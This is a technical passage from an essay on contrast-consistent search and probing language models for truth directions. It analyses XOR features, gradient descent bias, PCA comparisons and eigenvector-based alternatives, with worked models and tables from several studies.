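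*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studies a one-layer network in which the by-product can be traced exactly. The network was trained to compute the AND of every pair among 100 yes-or-no inputs, with three switched on at a time. It had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, so the pairs could not each have their own neuron. Training instead gave each neuron either a small positive weight or a larger negative weight for each input, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights for those inputs, and a suitable weighted sum of the classes gives the AND. A different weighted sum gives the XOR, although nothing in training rewarded it.

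In Newgas's worked example, a linear probe can read one input alone with weights no larger than 4 on the four classes, but it needs a weight of 13⅓ on one of them to read the XOR. Regularisation usually penalises large weights, so a supervised probe that could use either feature will tend to learn the single input. Newgas notes that some forms of regularisation can reverse this preference.

He also found similar readouts when he froze the first layer at random values, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's result for a shuffled model. Most likely, random weights suffice under some conditions, such as few active features or many redundant copies, and a shuffled LLaMA-2-13B does not meet them. Nobody has traced a useless XOR in a full-sized model to its origin. Shah expected both kinds of explanation to be partly right, with strong XORs arising because they are useful and weak ones arising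 by accident. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

### What XOR directions do to generalisation

Marks originally rejected the idea that XOR directions are everywhere because linear probes often work on data somewhat unlike their training data. He argued that probes should not generalize this way if those directions were everywhere.

Suppose someone trains a probe to detect feature a on data in which feature b is never present. There, a and "a XOR b" are the same, so the probe can use the direction for either feature, or both. Suppose also that a is coded as ±1 and shifts the activation by r·a along its own direction. The shift along the XOR direction, which is perpendicular to the first, is a when b is absent and −a when b is present. Logistic regression will weight the two directions in the ratio r to 1. The probe's score is then (r² + 1)a in training and (r²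 − 1)a on data where b is present.

Marks considered the case r = 1, where both directions are equally salient. The score drops to zero when b appears, and the probe's accuracy falls to chance. Shah's reply corresponds to a case like r = 2, where the score falls from 5a to 3a and the probe still classifies every example correctly. If r is below 1, the score changes sign and the probe misclassifies nearly every example.

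All three cases seem to occur. Marks trained a truth probe on statements that began with "Alice:", and it worked well on those that began with "Bob:". His PCA plots are consistent with this, since "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third components, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. But a probe trained on affirmative statements did much worse on negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain that failure with a model that contains an XOR term. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate each activation as

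μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement, whereas t_P points the opposite way for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two. In LLaMA3-8B, this mixture separated true from false affirmative statements with little overlap but did not accurately separate the negated ones, which is roughly Marks's case of r = 1. Training on both kinds of statement made it possible to isolate t_G, and Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral families.

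The product τp is an XOR with a natural interpretation. It is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed, which means the city is in the country. A model that evaluates negated statements plausibly has to compute this as an intermediate step.

In a smaller model, the XOR can be more salient than the plain feature. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, scoring each direction by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. It therefore ranked false negated statements above true ones about 92% of the time, as the calculation predicts for r below 1. Vicidomini then mixed affirmative pairs of true and false statements with negated pairs, and computed the direction along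 which the differences within pairs were largest. This direction was close to t_P (a cosine of 0.959, where 1 means the same direction) and far from t_G (0.157). The evidence is one independent researcher's preprint on one small model, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a plain feature is always more salient than an XOR.

A researcher training a supervised probe can respond by varying the training data, as Bürger and colleagues did with negation. Marks doubted that this would work in general, because nobody can vary every feature a model represents, let alone every combination of them. He thought researchers would mostly have to hope that the XOR directions are too weak to matter.

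That hope does not extend to CCS. Supervised training often favours a plain feature over its XORs because the plain feature is stronger or needs smaller weights. CCS excludes the plain features, since they either disappear when the means are subtracted or fail the consistency term. It must therefore choose among XORs, one of which is truth. The way contrast pairs are built affects which XORs are available. Bürger and colleagues paired each affirmative statement with its negation when they ran CCS. The product τp has the same value in both members of such a pair, so the consistency term penalises t_P. Even so, CCS averaged 84.8% on unseen topics, against 94.6% for logistic regression, and its accuracy varied far more between runs.

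On film reviews, the rival features can be simple. Marks had long wondered how the small models in the first CCS experiments could follow such convoluted prompts, and he saw an answer in XORs of single words. Reviews that contain "awesome" are mostly favourable, so the XOR of "awesome" with "positive" is a good guide to whether the completed statement is true. A probe could combine several such XORs and do well on held-out reviews even if the model had never evaluated the statement.

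## How does gradient descent choose among probes that fit equally well?

Any XOR with the label word that the model represents along its own direction can bring the CCS loss close to zero, so the outcome of a run depends on where the weights start and how gradient descent moves them. With only two features, one can follow the weights exactly. The two-feature model below, its numbers and the calculations that build on it are not from the published papers.

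### Two features with the same loss

Take the film reviews with "Shed" or "Banana" appended, and keep only the two parts of the activation that change sign between the copies. Let t be 1 if "positive" is the right answer and −1 if it is not, and let h be 1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana". The two are independent, and all four combinations are equally common. The activations are

x⁺ = (a·t, b·h) and x⁻ = −x⁺

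where a and b are positive numbers that give the strength of each feature (b no longer stands for the probe's offset, which is zero here). The variance is a² along the truth axis and b² along the rival's axis, so the rival is more salient when b is larger than a.

The probe's score for x⁺ is aθ₁t + bθ₂h, and its score for x⁻ is the negative of that. The two outputs sum to one for any weights, so only the confidence term of the loss remains. If the score has size m, the less likely copy gets probability σ(−m) and the loss for the pair is σ(−m)². A probe with θ₂ = 0 tracks truth and a probe with θ₁ = 0 tracks the appended word, but in both cases the loss approaches zero as the nonzero weight grows.

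Call A = a|θ₁| the truth term and B = b|θ₂| the rival term. On half the questions the two terms have the same sign, and the score has size A + B. On the other half they oppose each other, and the score has size |A − B|. Suppose A is larger at the start. The probe is least confident where the terms oppose each other, and the loss is steepest there. (The slope of σ(−m)² is 0.25 at m = 0, about 0.11 at m = 1 and about 0.03 at m = 2.) On these questions the truth term decides the answer, so the probe becomes more confident if the truth term grows or the rival term shrinks. On the other questions it would help if either term grew, but the slope there is smaller. Write s(m) for the slope and τ for training time. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the terms change at the rates

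dA/dτ = ½a²[s(A − B) + s(A + B)]

dB/dτ = −½b²[s(A − B) − s(A + B)]

Since s falls as m rises, A always grows and B always shrinks. A increases without limit and B goes to zero, so the probe ends up tracking truth. If B starts larger, the roles are reversed and the probe ends up tracking the rival.

For example, let truth have strength a = 1 and the rival have strength b = 3, and start from θ = (0.6, 0.1). The truth term is then 0.6 and the rival term is 0.3. The truth term grows at a rate of 0.16, while the rival term falls at a rate of 0.40. Gradient descent favors truth even though the rival is three times as strong, and the rival's greater strength only makes its term fall faster.

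In this model, training makes the probe more confident but never changes its answers. The score has the same sign as its larger term, and that term stays larger throughout training. The untrained probe already sorts the reviews perfectly, either by tone or by appended word.

### How often does truth win?

If θ₁ and θ₂ start as independent draws from the same normal distribution, all starting directions are equally likely. The probe finds truth if the angle between its starting direction and the truth axis is less than arctan(a/b). That angle can be at most 90 degrees, so the share of seeds for which the probe finds truth is (2/π)·arctan(a/b).

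PCA on the differences within pairs does not depend on a random starting point. The differences are (2at, 2bh), so their variance is 4a² along the first axis and 4b² along the second, and PCA returns the axis with the larger variance.

| Strength of the rival relative to truth (b/a) | Seeds that find truth | PCA finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 80% | Truth |
| 1 | 50% | Undetermined |
| 2 | 30% | The rival |
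| 3 | 20% | The rival |
| 10 | 6% | The rival |

Burns and colleagues start each run from a random weight vector of length one. This gives the same shares, because only the direction matters. But they also keep only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which favors the stronger feature. Late in training, the loss is about 1/(4a²τ) for a run that found truth and 1/(4b²τ) for a run that found the rival. Both go to zero, but at any given time the run that found the stronger feature has the lower loss. If b = 3a, the rival's loss is about nine times lower, and the chance that all ten runs find truth is about one in eight million, so the run with the lowest loss almost certainly tracks the rival. In this model, selecting by loss makes CCS look stable by making it agree with PCA.

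The strengths depend on the scale of the axes, which is partly the researcher's choice. Dividing the second coordinate by 3 turns b = 3a into b = a. This loses no information, since a probe can undo the change by multiplying θ₂ by 3. But the share of seeds that lead to a truth probe rises from 20% to 50%, because the random start and the gradient steps do not adjust to the new scale.

Published experiments scale the activations differently. Burns and colleagues divide them by a single number based on their average length, which leaves b/a unchanged, and describe the choice as not essential. Farquhar and colleagues divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation. In the two-feature model, that would make both strengths equal to 1, so half the seeds would yield a probe for truth however strong the rival had been. In a real model, each feature is usually spread over many coordinates, so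 the same step changes the relative strengths in ways nobody chose.

### What the loss rewards when the weights are small

The pull towards strong features is not peculiar to pairs that mirror each other exactly. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the probe's scores for the two copies of any question. Near zero, σ(z) is approximately ½ + z/4. The original confidence term is then approximately

min(p⁺, p⁻)² ≈ ¼ + ¼·min(z⁺, z⁻) = ¼ + ⅛(z⁺ + z⁻) − ⅛|z⁺ − z⁻|

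Mean subtraction makes z⁺ and z⁻ each average zero over the dataset, so the middle term drops out of the average, leaving ¼ minus one eighth of the mean of |θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻)|. The consistency term is approximately (z⁺ + z⁻)²/16, which is negligible by comparison when the scores are small. At the start of training, the loss therefore mostly rewards a probe for giving the two members of each pair very different scores.

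This is close to PCA, which maximises the mean square of the projected differences, whereas the small-weight loss rewards their mean absolute value. *Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares Algorithms for L1-Norm Principal Component Analysis* (2016) describes a known variant of PCA with this second objective, and notes that one algorithm for it reaches only a local optimum. In the two-feature model, among weight vectors of length one, the mean square is proportional to a²θ₁² + b²θ₂², which has its only peak, apart from the mirror image, on the stronger feature. The mean absolute value is proportional to the larger of a|θ₁| and b|θ₂|, which has a peak on each axis, and a probe that starts near the lower peak climbs that one. The result of CCS can therefore depend on where it starts, while PCA gives the same result every time.

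Schouten and Bloem reach a similar conclusion geometrically. A probe can raise its confidence by lengthening its weight vector, but this changes none of its answers. If the length is fixed, the probe can raise its confidence only by turning towards directions in which the activations vary more. They add that good consistency means little along a direction where the activations hardly vary, because every output there is close to one half.

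For small weights, the symmetrical confidence term that Farquhar and colleagues introduced is approximately ¼ − ⅛(|z⁺ − z⁻| + |z⁺ + z⁻|). Unlike the original term, it therefore also rewards features that the two copies share, such as the appended word itself. A probe that outputs 0.6 for both copies of a "Shed" review and 0.4 for both copies of a "Banana" review lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.2. The consistency term prevents the probe from lowering the loss any further with that feature alone. Adding weight on any feature that differs between the copies lowers the loss again, so the probe does not get stuck there, but for part of its training it may follow a feature that violates consistency.

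The expansion only roughly describes actual runs. With the scaling that Farquhar and colleagues used, the starting scores are typically about 1 in size, and the slope of the confidence term there is less than half its value at zero. The result for two features does not depend on the expansion.

### Training on its own answers

In the two-feature model, the confidence term trains the probe as if its current answers were correct labels. Researchers call this self-training and have studied it as a way to adapt a classifier to new data. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses a linear classifier with two groups of inputs: a signal that determines the correct label, and a spurious feature that matched the label in the original training data but is unrelated to it in the new data. Training on the new data uses no labels and minimises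 e^(−|w·x|), which is large when the classifier is unsure. Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this loss is equivalent to labelling the data with the current classifier, taking one gradient step on those labels, and repeating.

Their main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, self-training shrinks the weight on the spurious feature to zero, even though the loss is not convex and has bad local minima. One condition is that the classifier must already be fairly accurate on the new data, with a substantial part of its weight on the signal and little reliance on the spurious feature. If it starts with no weight on the signal, self-training increases the weight on the spurious feature, because this moves every score further from zero. The same can happen from an accurate start if most examples are already classified with great confidence and a few have scores near zero.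 The confident examples then have almost no effect on the weights, and the uncertain ones increase the weight on the spurious feature.

Chen and colleagues use labelled data to get a good starting probe, but CCS has no labels. Their theorem requires the weights on the signal to have a length of at least ½, whereas a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction. The theorem also assumes that the spurious feature is normally distributed while the signal forms separate clusters, which gives the signal an advantage. But the presence or absence of a word like "Shed" forms clusters as clean as those of truth. The theorem therefore gives some reason to hope that CCS can improve a probe that already mostly tracks truth, but it doesn't explain how CCS would find such a probe.

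### What changes when there are labels

Training with labels removes the dependence on the starting point, but gradient descent is still biased toward strong features. Suppose someone trains a probe on x⁺ with the correct labels t, but every favourable review in the training set contains "Shed" and every hostile one contains "Banana". Then h = t throughout, so a probe for truth, a probe for the appended word and any mixture of the two with positive weights all classify the training set perfectly.

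Every training example, multiplied by its label, is the same point (a, b). The gradient therefore always points along (a, b), and after any amount of training the weights are

θ = θ_start + c·(a, b)

where c keeps growing. Eventually the start is negligible and the weights point along (a, b).

This is a simple case of a general result that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied logistic regression without regularisation on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. No finite weights minimise the loss, because scaling up weights that separate the data always lowers it. Under gradient descent, the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and their direction approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. When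 the weights are large, examples far from the boundary have exponentially smaller gradients than those near it, so the nearest examples determine the direction. This holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, even though the loss has no margin term. For the reviews, the margin is (aθ₁ + bθ₂)/‖θ‖, which is largest when θ points along (a, b).

The probe's preference becomes visible on conflict cases, which are examples where the two features give opposite answers. A favourable review with "Banana" is one. There h = −t, and the score of the trained probe is proportional to

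a·(at) + b·(−bt) = (a² − b²)t

This is the earlier result for XOR directions, with a in place of r and b in place of 1. If the rival is stronger, the probe gets every conflict case wrong, even though all the labels are correct and its training accuracy is 100%.

A single conflict case in the training set changes the direction that gradient descent converges to. The probe then has to classify both kinds of review correctly, and the direction with the largest margin is (1, 0), which is truth alone. But convergence can be extremely slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls roughly as one over the number of steps, while the distance from the final direction typically falls only as one over the logarithm of that number.

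The starting weights can also affect the probe's answers long into training. Suppose a probe is trained on the earlier set without conflict cases, with a = 1 and b = 1.1, and its weights start at (1, 0), entirely on truth. In the limit, it gets every conflict case wrong. But with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 4.6 million steps to change its answers on those cases, and by then the training loss is about 0.00001. Anyone who stopped training at a sensible point would have a probe that tracks truth because of its starting weights.

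The theorem also helps explain the late stage of CCS. Once the probe's answers are settled, they act as the labels, and the loss has the exponential tail that the theorem needs. In the original two-feature model, where t and h are independent, a probe that has settled on truth is trained on reviews of both kinds, so the direction with the largest margin is again (1, 0), which is where the gradient flow went. The starting point determines which answers become the labels, and further training never reverses them. If t and h agree on every unlabelled question, CCS also ends up along (a, b) and fails on conflict cases exactly as the supervised probe does.

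### Underspecification and simplicity bias

A training procedure is underspecified if many solutions satisfy it equally well but behave differently in ways that matter to the user. Farquhar and colleagues call CCS underspecified because of their first theorem. The supervised probe trained with h = t is also underspecified, but only on conflict cases.

Training a probe with several seeds can reveal underspecification if the results disagree, as when CCS finds truth on one seed and the rival on another. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the data determine the direction. After long enough training, every seed of the supervised probe gives the same direction, and if b is larger than a, they all fail on the same conflict cases. The seeds agree because the optimiser favours the same direction each time, even though other directions fit the data equally well. PCA has the same problem because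 it has no random start, so it gives the same result on every run whether or not the data are underspecified.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that fits, even when others fit equally well. It gives a linear probe no reason to favour truth over a contrived feature such as the XOR of "Shed" with "positive". The language model has already computed both features, and each is a single direction in the probe's input, so neither is simpler for the probe. In the two-feature model, truth and the rival feature differ only in strength, which depends on how the language model writes each one into its activations. To argue from simplicity that the probe will favour truth, one would therefore need to show that the language model writes simple features more strongly.

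### What the two-feature model leaves out

Both groups of researchers trained their CCS probes with AdamW, a version of the optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The margin result may not apply to probes trained this way. Soudry and colleagues multiplied one coordinate of a small dataset by 20 and trained on it with gradient descent and with Adam. Gradient descent approached the direction with the largest margin, but after two million passes through the data Adam had not. In the supervised case with h = t, Adam moves both weights by nearly the same amount at each step, so they grow along (1, 1) instead of (a, b). The score on conflict cases is then proportional to (a − b)t, so the stronger feature still wins, though by less. In the CCS case, small Adam steps also raise the larger term and lower the smaller one, so the same feature wins. These calculations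 assume that each feature has its own coordinate. When features are spread over many coordinates, it is harder to predict which probe Adam will find.

Real runs also stop early. Burns et al. and Farquhar et al. both trained for 1,000 passes through the data. The weights on strong features settle quickly, but those on weak features barely change. If the rival feature is a tenth as strong as truth and its term starts small, that term shrinks by only about 7% while the slope of the loss falls a thousandfold. Large starting weights have a similar effect, since the slope is tiny wherever the scores are already large. A finished probe therefore probably mixes one or more learned strong features with many weak ones whose weights are still random.

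Growing weights may also partly explain Roger's observation that CCS probes had high loss on held-out questions but classified them well. Soudry and colleagues show that loss on held-out data can rise while accuracy improves, because larger weights increase the loss on every mistake. For CCS, a held-out pair with outputs near (1, 1) has a loss of nearly 2 under the original formula. One such pair in ten is enough to raise the average loss to about 0.2, yet the averaged prediction for that pair may still be right.

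The two axes in the model are at right angles, but features in a language model need not be. Schouten and Bloem point out that if another feature lies at an oblique angle to truth, the best direction for classifying statements is no longer the direction along which truth moves the activations. The angle can also change which feature the probe ends on. A probe that leans towards truth first moves along the truth direction, and if the rival's direction is at an acute angle to it, this raises the rival's score as well. While the weights are small, the rival's score rises faster than truth's whenever b times the cosine of the angle is greater than a. With b = 3a, this holds for any angle below about 70 degrees, so a probe that starts on truth can end on the rival.

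With three independent features of equal strength, the probe learns a single feature, as before, only if that feature's term starts out larger than the other two combined. Otherwise its answers follow the majority of the three features, and training makes it more confident in those answers. With normally distributed starting weights, about 22% of seeds produce a probe that tracks truth, 43% produce one that tracks one of the two rivals, and 35% produce one that follows the majority, which is right on 75% of the questions. A probe with 75% accuracy may therefore be following the majority rather than tracking a noisy version of truth.

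Real activations contain noise and many more than three features, so an untrained probe's score is a sum of many small contributions and is roughly normally distributed. For a normal distribution, the mean absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so a probe that maximises one also maximises the other. This makes the early stage of CCS nearly equivalent to PCA. Each feature's term grows at a relative rate proportional to the feature's variance. If a feature is three times as strong as truth, its term grows at nine times the relative rate and can become larger than truth's even if it starts much smaller. Under these conditions, the probe would probably find truth less often than the 20% in the table, and the choice of seed would matter less.

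## Does contrast-consistent search follow consistency or variance in practice?

If the early stage of CCS is nearly equivalent to PCA, then PCA on the differences within pairs should do almost as well as CCS. It does in Burns and colleagues' data, where PCA recovers about 98% of the accuracy of CCS. The gap of 1.1 points is not much larger than 0.8 points, their upper bound on the standard error of such averages. A natural reading is that the accuracy comes almost entirely from the contrast pairs, and that almost any method will find the right direction once they are built.

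### What PCA and CCS have in common

CCS trains an offset b, which PCA lacks, but the offset cancels when CCS classifies an answer, so it does not directly explain the small lead. The averaged prediction ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] is above one half exactly when p⁺ > p⁻. Since the sigmoid always increases, this happens exactly when θ·φ⁺ + b > θ·φ⁻ + b, which simplifies to θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0. Fry and colleagues derive this in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. PCA uses the same rule, so the two methods differ only in how they choose θ.

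Nor does PCA ignore consistency altogether. Write u and v for the scores θ·φ⁺ and θ·φ⁻ of the two copies. PCA maximises the average of

(u − v)² = u² + v² − 2uv

The part u² + v² resembles the confidence term because it is large when both scores are far from zero. The part −2uv resembles the consistency term because it is large when the scores are far from zero and have opposite signs. But in PCA, a large value of one part can make up for a small value of the other. The scores (1, −1) and (3, 1) both give (u − v)² = 4, although both scores in the second pair are positive. The original CCS loss is 0.07 for the first pair and 1.00 for the second.

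Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict, and inferred that the consistency condition has little effect. The agreement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because PCA also favors directions that give the two statements in a contrast pair opposite scores.

On T0, the model that Burns and colleagues left out of their averages, PCA reaches only 65.3% and CCS reaches 77.6%. CCS's lead need not come from its consistency term, because a third method, bimodal salience search, reaches 79.0% using only the differences within pairs. It looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, one on each side of zero. Its loss is the variance within the two clusters divided by the total variance, so stretching the activations along a direction does not change the result. PCA therefore probably missed a clean split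 into clusters along a direction of lower variance.

### Similar accuracy from different directions

Fry and colleagues compared the directions themselves. They kept θ at length one and minimised

λ·mean[(u + v)²] − (1 − λ)·mean[(u − v)²]

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 this is PCA on the differences. With λ = 1 it ignores the differences and only makes the sums small, which means that the two scores cancel. They chose λ in two ways: to match the direction of CCS probes, and to give the highest accuracy on the training labels. The averages below cover five datasets and the activations of UnifiedQA (encoder and decoder separately), DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. A cosine of 0 means a right angle.

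| Method | Test accuracy | Cosine with CCS probes |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.0% | 0.78 |
| New loss, λ matched to CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| New loss, λ tuned for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| PCA | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Random probes | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| Supervised probe | 86.7% | 0.36 |

PCA is slightly more accurate than CCS here, but it finds a very different direction. Imitating CCS required a λ above 0.97 in 17 of 20 cases. At such values, the objective penalizes variance in the sums more than 30 times as heavily as it rewards variance in the differences. So CCS apparently puts a lot of weight on making the two scores cancel.

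Some of this strong preference for small sums on the training set may be memorisation. Fry and colleagues trained on 600 pairs, and the UnifiedQA activations have 1,024 coordinates. After mean subtraction, the 600 sums φ⁺ + φ⁻ span at most 599 dimensions. That leaves at least 425 dimensions in which every training sum is exactly zero, even if the scores don't cancel on new questions.

The averages also hide large differences between CCS and PCA in both directions. On news topics with DeBERTa, CCS was 50% accurate and PCA 82.5%, while on Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, CCS was 94% accurate and PCA 77%. A probe's confidence did not indicate whether it had worked. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the probe on the UnifiedQA encoder gave confident outputs and was right 52% of the time, while the one on the decoder gave outputs close to one half and was right 98% of the time.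 Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities.

On film reviews with DeBERTa, CCS answered 95.5% of the test questions correctly and PCA 95.0%, so they disagreed on at most 9.5% of them. Yet the PCA direction was almost at right angles to the CCS probes, with an average cosine of only 0.06.

### One feature, many directions

That observation affects how to interpret the 20 mutually perpendicular CCS probes in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*. In the online discussion, Burns replied to Roger that many boundaries can divide two well-separated clusters, and that the important factor is the number of probes that sort the questions differently.

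Two probe directions can be at right angles and still track the same feature. For example, if every true statement is at (1, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each classify every statement correctly. A probe can still classify them all after the first coordinate is deleted, because the second is enough. Deleting the component along (1, 1) instead moves every statement to (0, 0), so no probe can tell them apart.

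When Roger removed the direction that CCS had found, CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA fell from 92% to 91%. When he removed the direction between the mean activations of false and true statements, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is really one truth-like feature. But a commenter got the same drop with artificial data, so it may be due more to linear algebra than to anything about language models.

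This evidence clearly shows that the direction is not unique, but the feature may still be. The experiments cannot settle whether it is, because Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, where another feature is less likely to be a serious alternative to truth.

Roger found that random, untrained probes average about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, which is evidence about salience. Choosing the better of a probe and its mirror image explains little of this, since coin flips on 400 test questions would average only about 52% after the same choice. Burns fairly pointed out that going from 75% to 95% is still a fivefold reduction in errors, but 75% is remarkable for an untrained probe.

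A rough calculation, not from the published papers, shows how strong the feature must be. Suppose each difference φ⁺ − φ⁻ is ±m plus noise, where m is a fixed vector, the sign depends on the right answer, and the noise is spread over many dimensions. A random direction then has an average accuracy of

½ + arctan(r)/π

where r² is the variance due to the right answer divided by the total variance of the noise. An accuracy of 75% requires r = 1, so the right answer accounts for half of all the variance in the differences. An accuracy of 55% would require only about 2%. On the easy datasets, then, PCA could hardly miss the feature, and good results for CCS there are weak evidence that its consistency term matters.

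Roger also trained one CCS probe on all the datasets at once, and it was nearly as accurate as separate probes trained on each dataset. Like the transfer results of Burns and colleagues, this suggests that the datasets share a feature.

Another of Roger's results suggests that salience matters when the task gets harder. Adding "That's right!" after the answer sharply lowered the accuracy of CCS on the last layer of GPT-J. It had no such effect on logistic regression, so the activations still contained the information that CCS no longer found. The added words hurt CCS less eight layers before the last.

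### Removing one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B (2023), using nine datasets and 30 seeds for each. To test the two terms of the loss separately, they also trained probes with only one of the terms on the five datasets where CCS worked well. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation across seeds, for activations at the answer word.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
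|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0% | 100 ± 1% | 66 ± 11% |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 ± 0% | 96 ± 8% | 64 ± 13% |
| Cities | 99 ± 0% | 98 ± 4% | 70 ± 14% |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0% | 94 ± 0% | 67 ± 9% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0% | 81 ± 9% | 60 ± 6% |

Contrast-consistent search depends less on its consistency term than on its confidence term. The consistency term still helps, mostly by making results stable. On IMDb, it raised the mean by six points and reduced the spread between seeds from nine points to less than one.

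If the confidence term only stopped the probe from outputting one half for every input, the consistency term should be enough once that solution is blocked in another way. Schouten and Bloem tried blocking it by fixing the length of θ at one, by restricting θ to directions in which the training data vary, and by doing both. Accuracy with the consistency term alone stayed between 58% and 77%.

This is because the consistency term is easiest to satisfy along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose the two copies score 1.2 and −0.8 along one direction, and 0.02 and 0.03 along another. Only the first direction separates the copies, but its consistency term is 0.006, while the second's is 0.00016, about forty times lower. The confidence term corrects this by favouring high-variance directions.

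Schouten and Bloem tested whether contrast-consistent search favors high-variance directions by measuring how much of each learned weight vector lay along the top principal components of the activations. With the consistency term alone, the share was close to zero. Adding the confidence term increased it. With the confidence term alone on IMDb, the average cosine between the weight vector and the first component was above 0.5.

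### Relative contrast consistency

In the example above, the sum of the scores is 0.4 along the first direction and 0.05 along the second. The first sum is larger, but it is small relative to the scores themselves. Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should look for this, and call it relative contrast consistency. It can be measured as a difference,

mean[(u + v)²] − mean[u² + v²] = 2·mean[uv]

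which is most negative when large scores have opposite signs. One could instead start from the differences between the scores and maximise

mean[(u − v)²] − mean[u² + v²] = −2·mean[uv]

but this is the same problem with the sign reversed. Compared with PCA, it drops u² + v² and keeps only the reward for opposite scores.

The problem can be solved without gradient descent. Let M be the average over all pairs of the matrix ½[φ⁺(φ⁻)ᵀ + φ⁻(φ⁺)ᵀ]. Then the mean of uv is θᵀMθ. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Mθ = κθ for some number κ, its eigenvalue. If an eigenvector θ has length one, θᵀMθ = κ. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, and the next best at right angles to it is the eigenvector with the second most negative. Schouten and Bloem rank the eigenvectors so that the strongest contrast comes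 first. The method has no random starting weights, so its results don't vary between seeds.

They also define a ratio,

mean[(u + v)²] / mean[u² + v²]

which is 0 when the scores always cancel, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are always equal. This too leads to an eigenvalue problem. On most of the nine datasets the two versions had nearly the same accuracy. Both matched CCS where CCS was stable, and where it was not, they generally fell between its best and worst seeds.

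The difference version still favors strong features. In the two-feature model of truth and an appended word, v = −u for every θ, so −2·mean[uv] is twice the variance of the score, and the top eigenvector is whichever feature is stronger, as in PCA. The ratio version does not depend on strength, but in that model it is 0 for truth, the appended word and every mixture of them, so it gives no basis for choosing among them. Relative consistency can exclude a direction that varies without reversing between the copies, but it cannot rank two features that both reverse perfectly unless their strength is also taken into account.

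The method has the advantage of returning a list of directions. Schouten and Bloem gave it four statements about each city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether they would be true with any "not" removed, and the third separated negated from affirmative statements. These results agree with the shared truth and polarity directions that Bürger and colleagues had found.

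### Where consistency makes the difference

Most of the evidence so far favours variance, but it comes mainly from activations at the answer word. The two copies differ in that word, so the contrast tends to dominate the activations there. Schouten and Bloem also probed the full stop that follows. The table gives the median accuracy of CCS over 30 seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The last column is for the top eigenvector of the difference version.

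| Dataset | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | Eigenvector, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% (100–100) | 100% | 92% (92–92) | 56% | 93% |
| Translation | 99% (99–99) | 98% | 99% (99–99) | 99% | 99% |
| Cities | 99% (99–99) | 99% | 98% (98–99) | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon | 94% (94–94) | 94% | 93% (92–93) | 53% | 93% |
| IMDb | 87% (86–88) | 87% | 88% (87–89) | 87% | 89% |
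| EntailmentBank | 86% (84–87) | 82% | 93% (48–94) | 86% | 89% |
| SNLI | 86% (49–90) | 77% | 85% (81–93) | 81% | 87% |
| COPA | 55% (51–68) | 54% | 47% (47–52) | 49% | 48% |
| RTE | 50% (46–61) | 49% | 57% (45–68) | 58% | 58% |

At the full stop, PCA falls to 51% on cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on comparisons. CCS stays at 92% or above on all three, and its results hardly vary between seeds. CCS therefore cannot simply be finding the direction of greatest variance in the differences, as PCA does.

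The accurate direction was still among the most salient ones. On cities and Amazon reviews, the second principal component classified 97% and 92% of the examples correctly, and on comparisons the fourth classified 94%. Schouten and Bloem think the component PCA ranked first was probably a direction with high overall variance, and the arithmetic supports this. PCA and the eigenvector method share the term −2uv, and the eigenvector method found the accurate direction with that term alone. The top component must therefore rank first because of u² + v². It is not known what this component tracks, but its scores vary widely and don't reliably reverse between the copies, like the scores (3, 1) in the earlier example.

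The claim that the consistency term hardly matters holds for most of the datasets and activations on which people first tested it, but not in general. Most plausibly, CCS tends to find a salient direction among those that reverse between the two copies. The consistency term excludes strong directions that do not reverse, and the confidence term favours the stronger of those that remain.

### When the strongest contrast is sentiment

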